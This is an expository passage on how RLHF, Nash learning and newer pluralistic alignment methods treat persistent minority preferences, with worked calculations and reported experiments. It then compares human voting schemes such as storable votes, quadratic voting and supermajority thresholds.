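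Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse how a minority fares under this method. In their model, all members of a group have the same list of weights, which can be pictured as an arrow of length one. An outcome scores higher the further it lies in the arrow's direction. If outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, two groups whose arrows are at right angles disagree on which outcome is better in half of all pairs. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, they disagree on five sixths of pairs.

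With a minority of 10%, the average is 0.9 times the majority's arrow plus 0.1 times the minority's. The share of disputes the minority wins is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. If the two arrows are at right angles, the average lies 6.3 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 6.3/90, or about 7% of disputes. If they are 150 degrees apart, the average lies 3.5 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 3.5/150, or about 2.3%.

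The minority gets less than its share because only the direction of the average matters. The more the groups disagree, the more the minority's arrow shortens the average instead of turning it. When the groups are directly opposed, as the ninety and the ten are on all ten questions, the average points in the same direction as the majority's arrow, so the minority gets nothing.

The minority does even worse if people misreport their values. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can tilt its own report the other way until the average matches the majority's true position. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where each group makes a fixed report and neither could do better by changing its own. For a minority of 10%, such an equilibrium exists whenever the groups' true positions are less than about 174 degrees apart. Beyond that,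 at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not coordinate, as long as they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Paid annotators seldom know either, so the figures for honest reports are probably the better guide to what averaging would do in practice. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average discourages individual misreporting, but in this model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest.

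### Nash learning and the fixed majority

Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival can beat, also gives the 90% majority their favourite answer every time. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, a policy gives the minority's answer with probability q and a rival always gives the majority's. When their answers match, they tie, which counts as 50% for each. When their answers differ, 90% of people prefer the rival's. On average, the rival is preferred 50% + 40% × q of the time. This is more than half whenever q is above zero, so the only unbeaten policy never gives the minority's answer.

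The same happens with a majority of any size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if support for an answer rises from just under half to just over half, both Nash learning and RLHF without a KL penalty switch from never giving it to always giving it. The majority preferences of Anna, Ben and Carla form a cycle, so Nash learning would give each of the three answers a third of the time.

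Developers who use Nash learning usually add a KL penalty, which lets the ten get their answer slightly more often. With an even starting policy and a penalty of strength 0.1, the odds on the majority's answer are e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55 to one, so the ten get their answer 1.8% of the time. These odds are lower than the 3.5 billion to one from score-based training because Nash learning uses the majority's win rate, which cannot exceed 100%, whereas a score gap has no upper limit. But because the two methods weigh the penalty against these different quantities, a strength of 0.1 does not mean the same thing in both.

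### What pooled comparisons leave out

RLHF and Nash learning both start from the share of people who prefer one answer to the other in each pair, which doesn't identify the dissenters.

Suppose 100 people answer ten questions, and each question splits them 90 to 10. In one population, the same ten people dissent every time. In another, a different ten dissent on each question, so everyone is in the majority nine times and in the minority once. The pooled data are identical, so a method that uses only these data must treat both populations alike and cannot give special protection to a persistent minority.

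Kim and colleagues show that, for the same reason, no method based on pooled pairs can carry out a random dictatorship when there are three or more answers. The following two populations illustrate the problem.

| | Rankings | Random dictatorship gives |
|---|---|---|
| First population | 90 people: A, B, C; 10 people: C, B, A | A 90%, C 10% |
| Second population | 80 people: A, B, C; 10 people: A, C, B; 10 people: B, C, A | A 90%, B 10% |

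In both populations, ninety people prefer A to B, ninety prefer A to C, and ninety prefer B to C. A method that receives only these numbers must give the same result for both populations, so it must be wrong about at least one.

Kim and colleagues also prove that, with M possible answers, no method can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share in every population. With ten answers, a group of 10% can therefore be sure of no more than 2%. The data do limit how large each group can be. If only 10% of people prefer C to A, at most 10% can have C as their favourite. The shares can be recovered exactly in one case, when all but two of the answers each have a specific alternative that everyone prefers. A single yes-or-no question meets this condition because it has only two answers.

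Pooled data also fail to show how much people care, even if people choose more consistently when they care more. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to her own utilities. If each of the ninety gains 2 from the majority's answer and each of the ten gains 5 from the other, the majority's answer wins 79.3% of comparisons, and the total gains are 180 against 50. If each of the ten gained 50 instead, and each of the ninety gained 2.007, the majority's answer would win just as often. But the total gains would be about 181 against 500, so the minority's answer would be better for the group as a whole. The win rate hardly reflects the minority's larger gain because people who already choose their own side almost every time can't choose it much more often when they care ten times as much.

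Asking each person more than one question recovers some of this information. Suppose all 100 people answer the same two of the ten questions. If there is a persistent minority, the same ten people dissent both times. If the dissenters change from question to question, twenty different people dissent once each.

Halpern and colleagues survey theorems that extend this idea to models in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. With one comparison per person, no method can distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. With two comparisons per person, and some conditions on the structure of the population, a developer can recover the whole distribution of types of people and then apply the Nash product or any other rule. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can also work, and the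 time they take to decide may indicate how much they care.

Any strength of preference recovered this way depends on how consistently people choose. A careful annotator would seem to care more than a hasty one, even if both had the same amount at stake. The method therefore still makes an interpersonal comparison, by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

### How much welfare can be lost

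Distortion measures how much average utility a method can lose because it lacks information about how strongly people hold their preferences. It is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method picks, in the worst case that fits the data. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number η (eta) describes how closely people's choices follow their utilities.

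Take η = 10. Suppose each of the ninety values the majority's answer at 0.023 and the minority's at 0, and each of the ten values the minority's answer at 1 and the majority's at 0. The ninety care so little that they choose almost at random, but the majority's answer still wins just over 50% of comparisons, so both Nash learning and RLHF without a penalty give it every time. The average utility is about 0.021, whereas the minority's answer would have given 0.1, nearly five times as much.

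This small example comes close to the theoretical limit. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Gölz and others that, when η is large and each person makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2. Nash learning achieves this limit. For RLHF without a penalty, the worst-case distortion is at least about η and at most some multiple of η².

A developer who cares about total welfare has a reason here to prefer Nash learning, but the ten in the minority do not. When everyone has equal stakes, the majority's answer always has the higher total welfare. Choosing it every time therefore gives a distortion of 1, the lowest possible value, even though the ten always lose.

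### Unanimous preferences that a reward model reverses

If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, a Borda count never ranks B above A. A real reward model may do so, because it cannot score each answer independently of the others. The simplest model with this restriction scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, as in the Moral Machine proposal, but uses a single set of weights fitted to everyone's comparisons.

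Suppose the two features are useful detail and bluntness. Everyone gives detail a weight of 1. The ninety give bluntness a weight of 10, and the ten give it −10.

| Answer | Detail | Bluntness |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0.01 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 5 | 2 |

All 100 people prefer X to W because X has slightly more detail and is no blunter. The other five comparisons split 90 to 10 in favour of the blunter answer. If the data contain every comparison equally often, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives weights of about 1.7 for bluntness and −0.07 for detail. The reward model therefore ranks W above X, even though everyone prefers X.

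The negative weight on detail compensates for a poor fit on other comparisons. Z is twice as blunt as Y, so the weight on bluntness predicts a more lopsided vote for Z over W than for Y over W, but both votes split 90 to 10. Z also has a lot of detail, so a negative weight on detail lowers its score and improves the fit. The difference between W and X is so small that predicting it correctly would hardly reduce the loss.

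In 2024 Ge and others proved that when a model scores answers by weighted sums of features, training it with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, will reverse a unanimous preference for at least one population. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an error in the proof, which they say can be corrected. They also describe a later result by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that more flexible scores, built from polynomials of limited degree, have the same problem. Replacing people's votes with majority labels does not solve it either. The model does respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons evenly cover all the directions in which answers can differ, but it can still go against a majority.

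A reward model with this fault could miss even trades that benefit both groups, and those trades were all the Pareto condition guaranteed the ten.

### From the formulas to production models

None of these calculations gives the rate at which a commercial model gives the minority's answer. The figure of 3.5 billion to one is the least reliable, because it assumes that training reaches its optimum. A model in training learns from answers that it generates itself, so once it generates the minority's answer only once in a million attempts, further training barely changes the odds. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, which can differ between companies. Halving all the scores while keeping β at 0.1 would reduce the odds from 3.5 billion to about 59,000 to one.

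The Borda result is also only approximate for real reward models. As Dong and colleagues explain, these models usually compute scores from features that a language model has learned, and two answers with the same features must get the same score. If the ten object to something the features do not represent, their objection cannot affect the scores. The linear example may exaggerate the opposite problem, since Ge's theorem assumes fixed features, while developers often train the features along with the weights.

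In practice, a model can answer a disputed moral question by describing both views, which might satisfy most people on both sides. Formulas with only two possible answers leave out this option, and it is unavailable when the system must act one way or the other, such as when deciding whether to warn a third party. Developers also combine RLHF with written principles, filters and other kinds of training, any of which could help or harm a minority.

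The limits on what pooled comparisons can reveal are more robust, because they do not depend on how a developer trains the model. If two populations produce the same data, a developer cannot tell them apart by optimising better, using a larger reward model or changing β. To find out whether the same ten people keep losing, the developer has to record who made each judgement and ask each person more than once.

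## Training experiments that try to keep minority preferences

If developers record which annotator made each judgement, they can fit a separate reward model for each group of like-minded annotators and then decide how to weigh the groups. In experiments on small language models, researchers have tried this and also methods that pool the annotators' comparisons but stop the trained model from overrepresenting the majority's preferences.

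### Training for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that later experiments usually use as their benchmark. The method first sorts annotators into groups without using group labels. It starts with several rough reward models, matches each annotator to the one that best predicts her choices, refits each model to its annotators, and repeats. It then trains the language model by maximin. At each step, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score, with the usual KL penalty.

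*MPO* (2025) relates this objective to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights always set to be least favourable to the current policy. For two opposed groups with equal stakes, such as the ninety and the ten, the weights settle at one half each. If the starting model gives each group's answer equally often, the trained model also gives the ten their answer half the time.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a theorem about standard RLHF that they call an impossibility result. It sets a minimum on how much less reward a group gets from a model trained on everybody's pooled comparisons than from a model trained for that group alone. This minimum grows with the share of people outside the group, so with two groups it is nine times as large for a group of 10% as for a group of 90%. But when groups conflict, any shared model, including one trained by maximin, leaves at least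 one of them worse off than a model of its own would.

Their first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. Standard RLHF produced very positive reviews without regard to length. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones in tests with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The film-review test is easier than the running example because a short, positive review satisfies everyone, whereas no answer to any of the ten questions does.

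Maximin also requires knowing which group is worse off, and comparisons between answers don't contain that information. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. If a developer added five points to every score in the majority's reward model, the model would predict the majority's choices just as well, but the majority would look five points better off. The group that the method treats as worse off can therefore depend on where the developer happens to set each reward model's zero point.

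### When the minority is very small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. The smaller the minority, the worse MaxMin-RLHF performed for it, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority reached about 20%. MaxMin-RLHF fits each reward model to one group's data, so a 1% minority supplies only 100 comparisons in a dataset of 10,000. The bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so it is roughly ten times as large with 100 comparisons as with 10,000.

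SharedRep-RLHF divides each reward model into two parts: a set of traits, such as brevity or correctness, that it learns from everyone's comparisons, and the weight each group gives to each trait. The minority's few comparisons then only have to determine its weights. The last step is maximin, as before.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on film reviews with GPT-2 and on school maths problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They invented the majority and minority groups and gave each a scoring formula. For reviews, the majority's score depended only on brevity, while the minority's depended 70% on positive tone and 30% on brevity. For maths, correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores, and the other 80% depended on brevity for the majority and on detailed, step-by-step explanation for the minority.

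The table shows how often a trained model's answer scored higher on the minority's formula than the answer of an ideal model, which was trained by maximin on the true formulas. A model as good as the ideal one would score higher about half the time.

| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 25% | 26% | 5% | 25% |
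| 10% | 28% | 32% | 11% | 29% |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 31% | 25% |
| 20% | 24% | 31% | 32% | 23% |

SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF in every review test and in the maths tests with minorities of up to 10%. MaxMin-RLHF did better in the maths tests with larger minorities. This roughly fits the theory, since a larger minority has enough data for its own reward model. But MaxMin-RLHF's maths results were also better with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, and a larger share of the data should not make them worse. Chance differences between training runs may therefore explain part of the pattern.

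When the minority gained, results for the majority were sometimes mixed. In the review test with a 5% minority, the majority's average score rose, but its win rate against the ideal model fell from 34% to 15%. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that MaxMin-RLHF's higher majority win rates may reflect a bias towards the majority.

A smaller test on dialogue used TinyLlama-1.1B and prompts from HH-RLHF. The majority valued both helpfulness and harmlessness, but harmlessness more, while the minority valued only helpfulness. With a 1% minority, the minority win rate was 34% for SharedRep-RLHF and 33% for MaxMin-RLHF. With a 10% minority, it was 32% for SharedRep-RLHF and 30% for MaxMin-RLHF.

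In this test the majority was the worse-off group when scored by its own formula, so maximin was supposed to help it. With a 1% minority, the majority's average score was −0.12 under MaxMin-RLHF and −0.33 under SharedRep-RLHF. SharedRep-RLHF, the newer method, therefore did worse by the maximin standard, despite slightly higher win rates for both groups. Maximin protects whichever group has the lowest scores, which need not be the minority.

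In both the film-review and maths experiments, the groups had something in common that SharedRep-RLHF could learn from. The less two groups share, the less the majority's data can help to estimate the minority's preferences. Maximin also requires more comparisons, because the method must identify the worst-served group correctly. Mukherjee and colleagues give a number of comparisons that is sufficient for this. In the simplest case, it is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the relevant difference between the groups, so halving that difference raises the number sixteenfold.

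### Finding groups from people's choices

Mukherjee and colleagues gave both methods each annotator's group as input. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* describes a test in which an algorithm had to infer the groups. Sixty simulated raters made 971 comparisons of answers to 20 prompts. Each rater belonged to a group that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and followed that preference 80 to 85% of the time. The algorithm sorted raters by the content and length of the answers they preferred. Its grouping scored 0.44 on an index where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match with the true groups.

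A single reward model for everyone predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, slightly worse than chance. Separate models for the three inferred groups predicted 67.9%. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 40.3% to 63.5%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

The paper calls two of the three groups minorities, but each group had 20 raters, so the experiment provides little evidence about small groups. It does show that pooling conflicting preferences can fail everyone. The experiment tested only the reward model, which was a simple statistical formula, and did not train a language model on its scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that a policy trained on a reward model with desirable properties may not have those properties itself.

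### Answering in proportion without group labels

Kim and colleagues use only pooled comparisons, which can put an upper limit on each group's size but can't determine the exact size. For each answer, their algorithm finds the lowest win rate against any rival and treats it as the maximum share of people whose favourite is that answer. It then gives each answer a probability proportional to that maximum.

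The two populations from the previous section produce identical comparisons. In both, 90% prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C. The ceilings are 90% for A, 10% for B and 10% for C, which add up to 110%. Dividing each by 1.1 gives A about 82% of the time and B and C about 9% each. In one population, 10% of people have C as their favourite, and in the other, 10% have B, so in both cases this minority gets its favourite about 9% of the time, close to its share. However, the remaining answer also appears about 9% of the time, although it is nobody's favourite. On a yes-or-no question, the ceilings add up to exactly 100%, so the minority gets its full 10%.

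A developer can calculate the sum of the ceilings from the data, and this sum determines the minimum share each group is guaranteed. If the sum is 1.1, every group gets at least 1/1.1, or 91%, of its proportional share. If the sum is 5, the guarantee drops to 20%. An answer that everyone ranks below some other answer has a ceiling of zero and never appears.

The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking. In the worst case, a group of 10% could raise its favourite to 55%, but in the first population above, the ten could raise C only from 9% to 10%, by pretending to prefer A to B.

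Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee groups a proportional minimum and always choose a Condorcet winner. They therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards the answers with the highest ceilings. At zero, the method is as proportional as possible, and at very high values it always picks a Condorcet winner if one exists.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, treating people with the same favourite film as a group. The main measure was how much of its proportional share the worst-off group received. At its most proportional setting, the method gave every group at least 49% of its share, while RLHF and Nash learning each left at least one group with nothing. But people preferred the method's choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

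Some loss on this second measure is unavoidable because it rewards siding with the majority. On a yes-or-no question that splits people 90 to 10, a policy that always gives the majority's answer beats a coin toss 70% of the time, compared with 66% for a proportional policy.

Kim and colleagues got weaker results when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common variant of RLHF that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. On questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated people and ten colours, the worst-represented group got 8.8% of its share under their method and almost nothing under DPO. In a larger test, another language model, GPT-4.1, supplied the preferences. When the groups differed over style, the figure rose from 38% under DPO to 50% under their method, but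 when they differed over how expert the answers should be, it rose only from 13% to 14%. Kim and colleagues attribute the unclear results in the larger test to noise from using GPT-4.1 to classify the answers, and they regard measuring proportionality in language models as an open problem.

#### Ensembles that reproduce disagreement

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira proposed training several reward models that disagree as often as people do, instead of estimating the size of each group. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward models that score the first higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If people split 90–10, nine of ten reward models would score the majority's answer higher and one would score the minority's higher. A developer could train a policy on each reward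 model and pick one policy at random for each use.

Calibration preserves the minority's share of each comparison but, like pooled data, doesn't record whether the same people dissent each time. Suppose the same 10% of people dissent on all ten questions. An ensemble of ten reward models, each dissenting on a different question, would be perfectly calibrated, but none of its models would represent those people.

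### Separating variety from closeness to the starting model

Slocum and colleagues take a different route, which they call Soft Preference Learning. It splits the KL penalty in two, so that variety and closeness to the starting model have separate strengths. Training maximises

average score + α × (variety of answers) − β × (unlikeliness under the starting model),

where entropy measures variety and cross-entropy measures unlikeliness. Setting α equal to β gives standard RLHF. On a yes-or-no question with a 90–10 split, the trained model's odds are

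odds on the majority's answer = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (90/10)^(1/α).

At α = 1, with an even-handed starting model, the ten get their answer 10% of the time, whatever the value of β.

Slocum and colleagues nevertheless recommend setting α between β and 1. They found that quality declines as α rises, and they suggest this may be partly because the data is noisy and amplifying the majority helps correct for that noise.

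The formula suggests a second reason. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.1, and the starting model makes a garbled sentence a millionth as likely as a fluent one. Raising that ratio to the power β/α, or 0.1, gives about a quarter, so the reward model has to rule out nearly all the garbled text on its own. In practice the decline was gradual, and the model seldom produced nonsense even at high settings.

But intermediate settings help the ten very little. Slocum and colleagues give an example in which doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2, with β at 0.1, makes stories noticeably more varied. At that setting, the ten would still get their answer only about once in 59,000 times.

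The main experiments measured variety and accuracy but not any group's share of the answers, and a model can give much more varied answers while still leaving out a particular minority's view. Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at higher sampling temperatures, the usual way to make a model's output more random. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off on all nine combinations of quality and variety that they measured. On hard maths problems with 128 attempts each, it beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%, although DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

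### Comparing the experiments

The experiments measured different things, so the table cannot rank the methods. It shows how each did against the comparison that its researchers chose.

| Method | Model | Groups | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedRep-RLHF, film reviews | GPT-2 | 1% minority | Minority's average score (ideal model: 0.81) | 0.69 | 0.59 (MaxMin-RLHF) |
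| SharedRep-RLHF, maths | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20% minority | Minority's average score (ideal model: 0.42) | 0.27 | 0.30 (MaxMin-RLHF) |
| Separate reward models, 60 raters | No language model trained | Three equal groups | Accuracy for the worst-served group | 63.5% | 40.3% (one reward model) |
| Kim and colleagues, films | No language model trained | People with the same favourite film | Lowest fraction of a proportional share | 49% | 0% (RLHF) |
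| Kim and colleagues, colours | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | People with the same favourite colour | Lowest fraction of a proportional share | 8.8% | About 0% (DPO) |
| Soft Preference Learning, hard maths | Mistral-7B | None | Problems solved in 128 attempts | 10% better | DPO |

The largest of these models have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Researchers also invented most of the groups. When they write a formula for a minority's taste and use it both to generate choices and to score the results, they know that the minority exists and what it wants. Real preference datasets seldom identify groups, and people within a group seldom agree so closely. The film rankings came from real people, but they disagreed only about taste, as in most of the other tests, and nobody in these experiments thought an answer was morally wrong.

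With real annotators, some apparent dissent would be carelessness, which maximin would handle badly. If an algorithm sorts the most careless 5% of annotators into their own group, no training can satisfy them because their choices follow no pattern, and their group's score may stay the lowest. Maximin would then keep adjusting the model to please them, making it worse for both the majority and the real minority.

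The tests also scored each answer separately and averaged the scores, which hides repeated losses. An average minority score of 0.3 could mean that every answer satisfied the minority slightly, or that three answers in ten satisfied it fully and the rest not at all. None of the methods records who lost before, so none can make the minority more likely to get its turn after each defeat, as the credit rule does.

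### A model for each person

Personalised models avoid choosing between groups by adapting to each user's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that this is now practical. A company can store a small set of adjustments for each user instead of a whole model, and one existing system runs thousands of these sets at once on a single graphics processor. On a benchmark of personalised writing tasks, models that adapted to the user outperformed others by 15 to 30%. These gains are averaged over users, so they don't show whether people with unusual preferences benefited most, as they should if the paper's argument is right.

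The main worry about a personalised language model is that it would reinforce whatever its user already thinks. Recommendation systems choose what people see, but a personalised model would also summarise and interpret it for them. The majority might then never hear the minority's evidence about a danger, and the minority might never hear a good answer to it. People also revise their values partly because something challenges them, and a model that always agrees with them removes that challenge.

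The paper treats this worry as serious but argues that shared models can narrow opinion too. It cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. It recommends that personalised models deliberately expose users to other views, and notes that many people don't want to hear only views like their own, a preference that a model can also learn.

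Privacy is a particular concern for minorities. The paper warns that a system can infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from preferences that seem harmless. A method that protects the ten by identifying them also creates a record that a hostile government or employer could use against them. Training separate reward models for groups carries the same risk.

The paper proposes letting users choose a model's style, tone and level of detail freely, but allowing personalisation on value-laden topics only with safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that could harm other people would stay the same for everyone, within limits that are set through open deliberation and that people could contest. The ten questions in the running example belong in this last category, so personalisation does not settle them.

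## How minority protections work among human voters

Human voters change their behaviour when the rule changes, unlike the simulated groups in training experiments. They save their influence for later votes, coordinate and make mistakes, so laboratory votes and real elections can show whether a protection still works once people respond to it.

### Saving votes for what matters most

Storable votes give everyone the same stock of votes for a series of decisions and let each person choose when to use them. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, studied a version in which each voter casts one regular vote on every proposal and also has a few bonus votes. A voter learns how much a proposal matters to her only when it comes up. She then adds as many bonus votes as she likes and keeps the rest for later proposals. The side with more votes wins. Perpetual voting,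 by contrast, compensates losers automatically.

A minority can therefore concentrate its votes on one proposal. The majority has more votes in total and can block the minority whenever the majority cares enough, so in theory the minority wins only when it cares a lot and the majority cares little.

Casella and colleagues tested this with 167 students at three American universities. In most committees, three members always wanted one result and two always wanted the opposite. One session used five against four. Each committee decided two proposals, and each student had two bonus votes. A computer drew the value of each proposal, from 1 to 100 points, and students earned those points when their side won. The computer then reshuffled the committees for another pair of proposals, up to 30 times, but nobody moved between the majority and the minority. In some sessions all members of a group had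 the same value for each proposal, and in others each member had a separate value.

| Sessions | Minority's win rate | Rate predicted by theory | Minority member's payoff as a share of a majority member's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2, shared values | 22–26% | 25% | 32–44% |
| 3 against 2, separate values | About 15% | 19% | 16–20% |
| 5 against 4, separate values | About 23% | 25% | 30% |

Under simple majority voting, every figure in the table would be zero. Casella and colleagues measured total welfare on a scale where tossing a coin for each proposal scores 0 and always favouring the side with more at stake scores 100. Storable votes scored 2 points higher than majority voting when the members of each group shared the same values, and 10 points lower when members had separate values. In the second case, the majority lost more from the minority's wins than the minority gained.

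In theory, a minority member should use both bonus votes on the first proposal if its value is above 50, and save both otherwise. Few students followed the theory exactly, but most cast more votes when they had more at stake. With separate values, half of them broke that pattern in no more than 10% of their choices, whereas someone choosing at random would break it about two thirds of the time. Majority members often put one bonus vote on each proposal, a mistake that reduced their expected payoff by only 4 to 8%. Minority members made this mistake less often, and it would have reduced their expected payoff by 15 to 50%. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey had already found in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* that total welfare came close to the theoretical prediction even though voters' strategies did not.

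The computer assigned sides and values at random, and the larger side wins by definition under majority voting, so there is little doubt that the voting rule caused the minority's wins. But the minorities in the experiment made up at least 40% of each committee. With two proposals, two bonus votes per person and shared values, a coordinated majority can block any minority below 40%. For example, ninety people could cast 180 votes on each proposal, while ten people could cast at most 30 on either.

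A longer series and more bonus votes would help the ten. Suppose each of the 100 people has 81 bonus votes to spread over ten questions, plus a regular vote on each. The ten can put 820 votes on one question. The ninety have 8,190 votes, an average of 819 per question, so they can't outvote the ten on every question. With nine questions or fewer, the ninety can always do so, however many bonus votes everyone has. A minority of 10% therefore needs about as long a series to win one question as it would under a proportional rule, but it can try to win the question it cares about most.

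The ten could win with fewer bonus votes if the ninety failed to coordinate. Casella and colleagues prove that, given enough bonus votes, any minority of two or more sometimes wins in at least one equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no voter can gain by changing only their own). In their construction, nine bonus votes per voter would be enough for the ten, who spend them all on the first question and win it by 100 votes to 90. A lone member of the ninety who spent all her bonus votes in response would raise the majority's total only to 99. The ninety could easily block the ten by acting together, so this protection lasts only until they coordinate.

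The ten have a weaker claim under total welfare than under proportionality. If everyone in a group cares equally strongly about a question, and each group's strength of feeling is drawn at random from the same range, the ten have more at stake in total on only one question in eighteen. If strength of feeling is instead drawn separately for each person, the averages of two large groups are nearly equal, so the larger group almost always has more at stake. Casella and colleagues conclude that in very large populations, only minorities whose members care about the same questions deserve protection on grounds of total welfare.

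### Votes that cost their square

Storable votes encourage people to spend all their votes on one question. Quadratic voting discourages this by charging the square of the number of votes cast on a question, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. *Voting Squared* (2015) proposed quadratic voting as a political remedy for the tyranny of the majority, arguing that supermajority rules, cumulative voting and judicially protected rights all work badly, for example by causing gridlock or corruption.

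Charging voters the square of the number of votes they buy makes that number a measure of intensity. Suppose a voter thinks each extra vote on a question has the same small chance of changing the result. The benefit of one more vote is proportional to her stake, while its cost rises in proportion to the number she has already bought. She stops when the two are equal, so someone with three times the stake buys three times as many votes. If everyone votes this way using money, and money is worth the same to each of them, the side with more at stake in total wins. But rich people can buy more votes, so some designs for a series of questions give everyone an equal budget of artificial credits.

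The equal budget changes who wins. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, set out a simple model in which a voter with C credits and stakes v₁ to v_K does best to buy

votes on question k = √C × v_k / √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_K²).

Each question then goes to the side with more at stake only if this fraction's denominator is about the same for everyone, which it isn't in the running example. Suppose again that each of the ten has 0.91 at stake on the first question and 0.01 on each of the others, while each of the ninety has 0.1 at stake on every question. Together, the ten have slightly more at stake on the first question, 9.1 against 9.0. If everyone has 100 credits, each of the ten spends nearly all of them on that question and buys about 10 votes, for a total of about 100. Each of the ninety spends 10 credits on it and buys about 3.2 votes, for a total of about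 285. The ninety win easily because spreading credits across questions buys more votes than concentrating them on one.

Under quadratic voting, if the majority spreads its credits evenly over ten questions, a minority needs at least 25 of the 100 people to win one of them. A minority of ten could win one only if there were at least 82 questions, compared with ten under storable votes. Quadratic voting with equal budgets therefore protects a small minority poorly, even though its supporters recommend it for intense minorities.

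Casella and Sanchez tested storable votes and a simplified form of quadratic voting on four measures that campaigners were preparing for California's 2016 ballot. The measures concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. They recruited 647 Californians online, asked how each would vote, and had each divide 100 points among the measures by importance. They then randomly assigned each person to one system. Under storable votes, each person had one bonus vote. Under the simplified quadratic system, each person could choose four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5 or a single vote worth 2.

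In both samples, every measure had the same result as under majority voting. Casella and Sanchez therefore created 10,000 artificial electorates from each sample by repeatedly drawing people from it at random, and looked for elections in which the less popular side won at least one measure. The welfare figures in the table are calculated from people's points, on a scale where 0% is the expected result of coin tosses and 100% is the best possible result. The first three rows average over four assumptions about how people use their votes, and the last row uses their actual choices.

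| | Storable votes sample | Quadratic voting sample |
|---|---|---|
| Elections with at least one minority win | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare under majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Welfare under the new system | 85% | 98% |
| Elections with a minority win in which welfare fell | 28% | 36% |

Both systems raised average welfare, though the differences weren't statistically significant. The minority wins were often mistakes when judged by voters' points. One likely reason is that people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic sample, 40% chose the single heavy vote, but only 24% should have, given their points.

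Random assignment makes the comparison between the systems fair, but the "minority" on each measure was only the side with fewer supporters. Casella and Sanchez had avoided measures likely to produce landslides, and the immigration measure lost by only 129 to 125 in one sample. Nobody belonged to a bloc that lost every time. If ten voters facing ninety opponents had all put their heaviest vote on one measure, those votes would have counted as 20 in total under either system, and the ninety could have outweighed them with one ordinary vote each.

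### Choosing a threshold before knowing one's side

A supermajority rule protects a minority well only if people choose a suitable threshold. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (2020), Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues told participants how much each person might gain or lose from a proposed change, and how likely each amount was. Participants chose how many votes the change would need to pass, then learned what they themselves would gain or lose, and voted.

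Participants generally set higher thresholds when opponents had more to lose than supporters had to gain, but they didn't adjust far enough, and they chose the best available rule less than half the time. On average, the rules they chose would have captured 63% of the possible gains, more than applying simple majority rule every time. Some rules protected the minority too little and others too much, and a few participants repeatedly protected the side with less to lose. Participants also voted against their own interests about 15% of the time, which lost another 5 to 15% of the gains.

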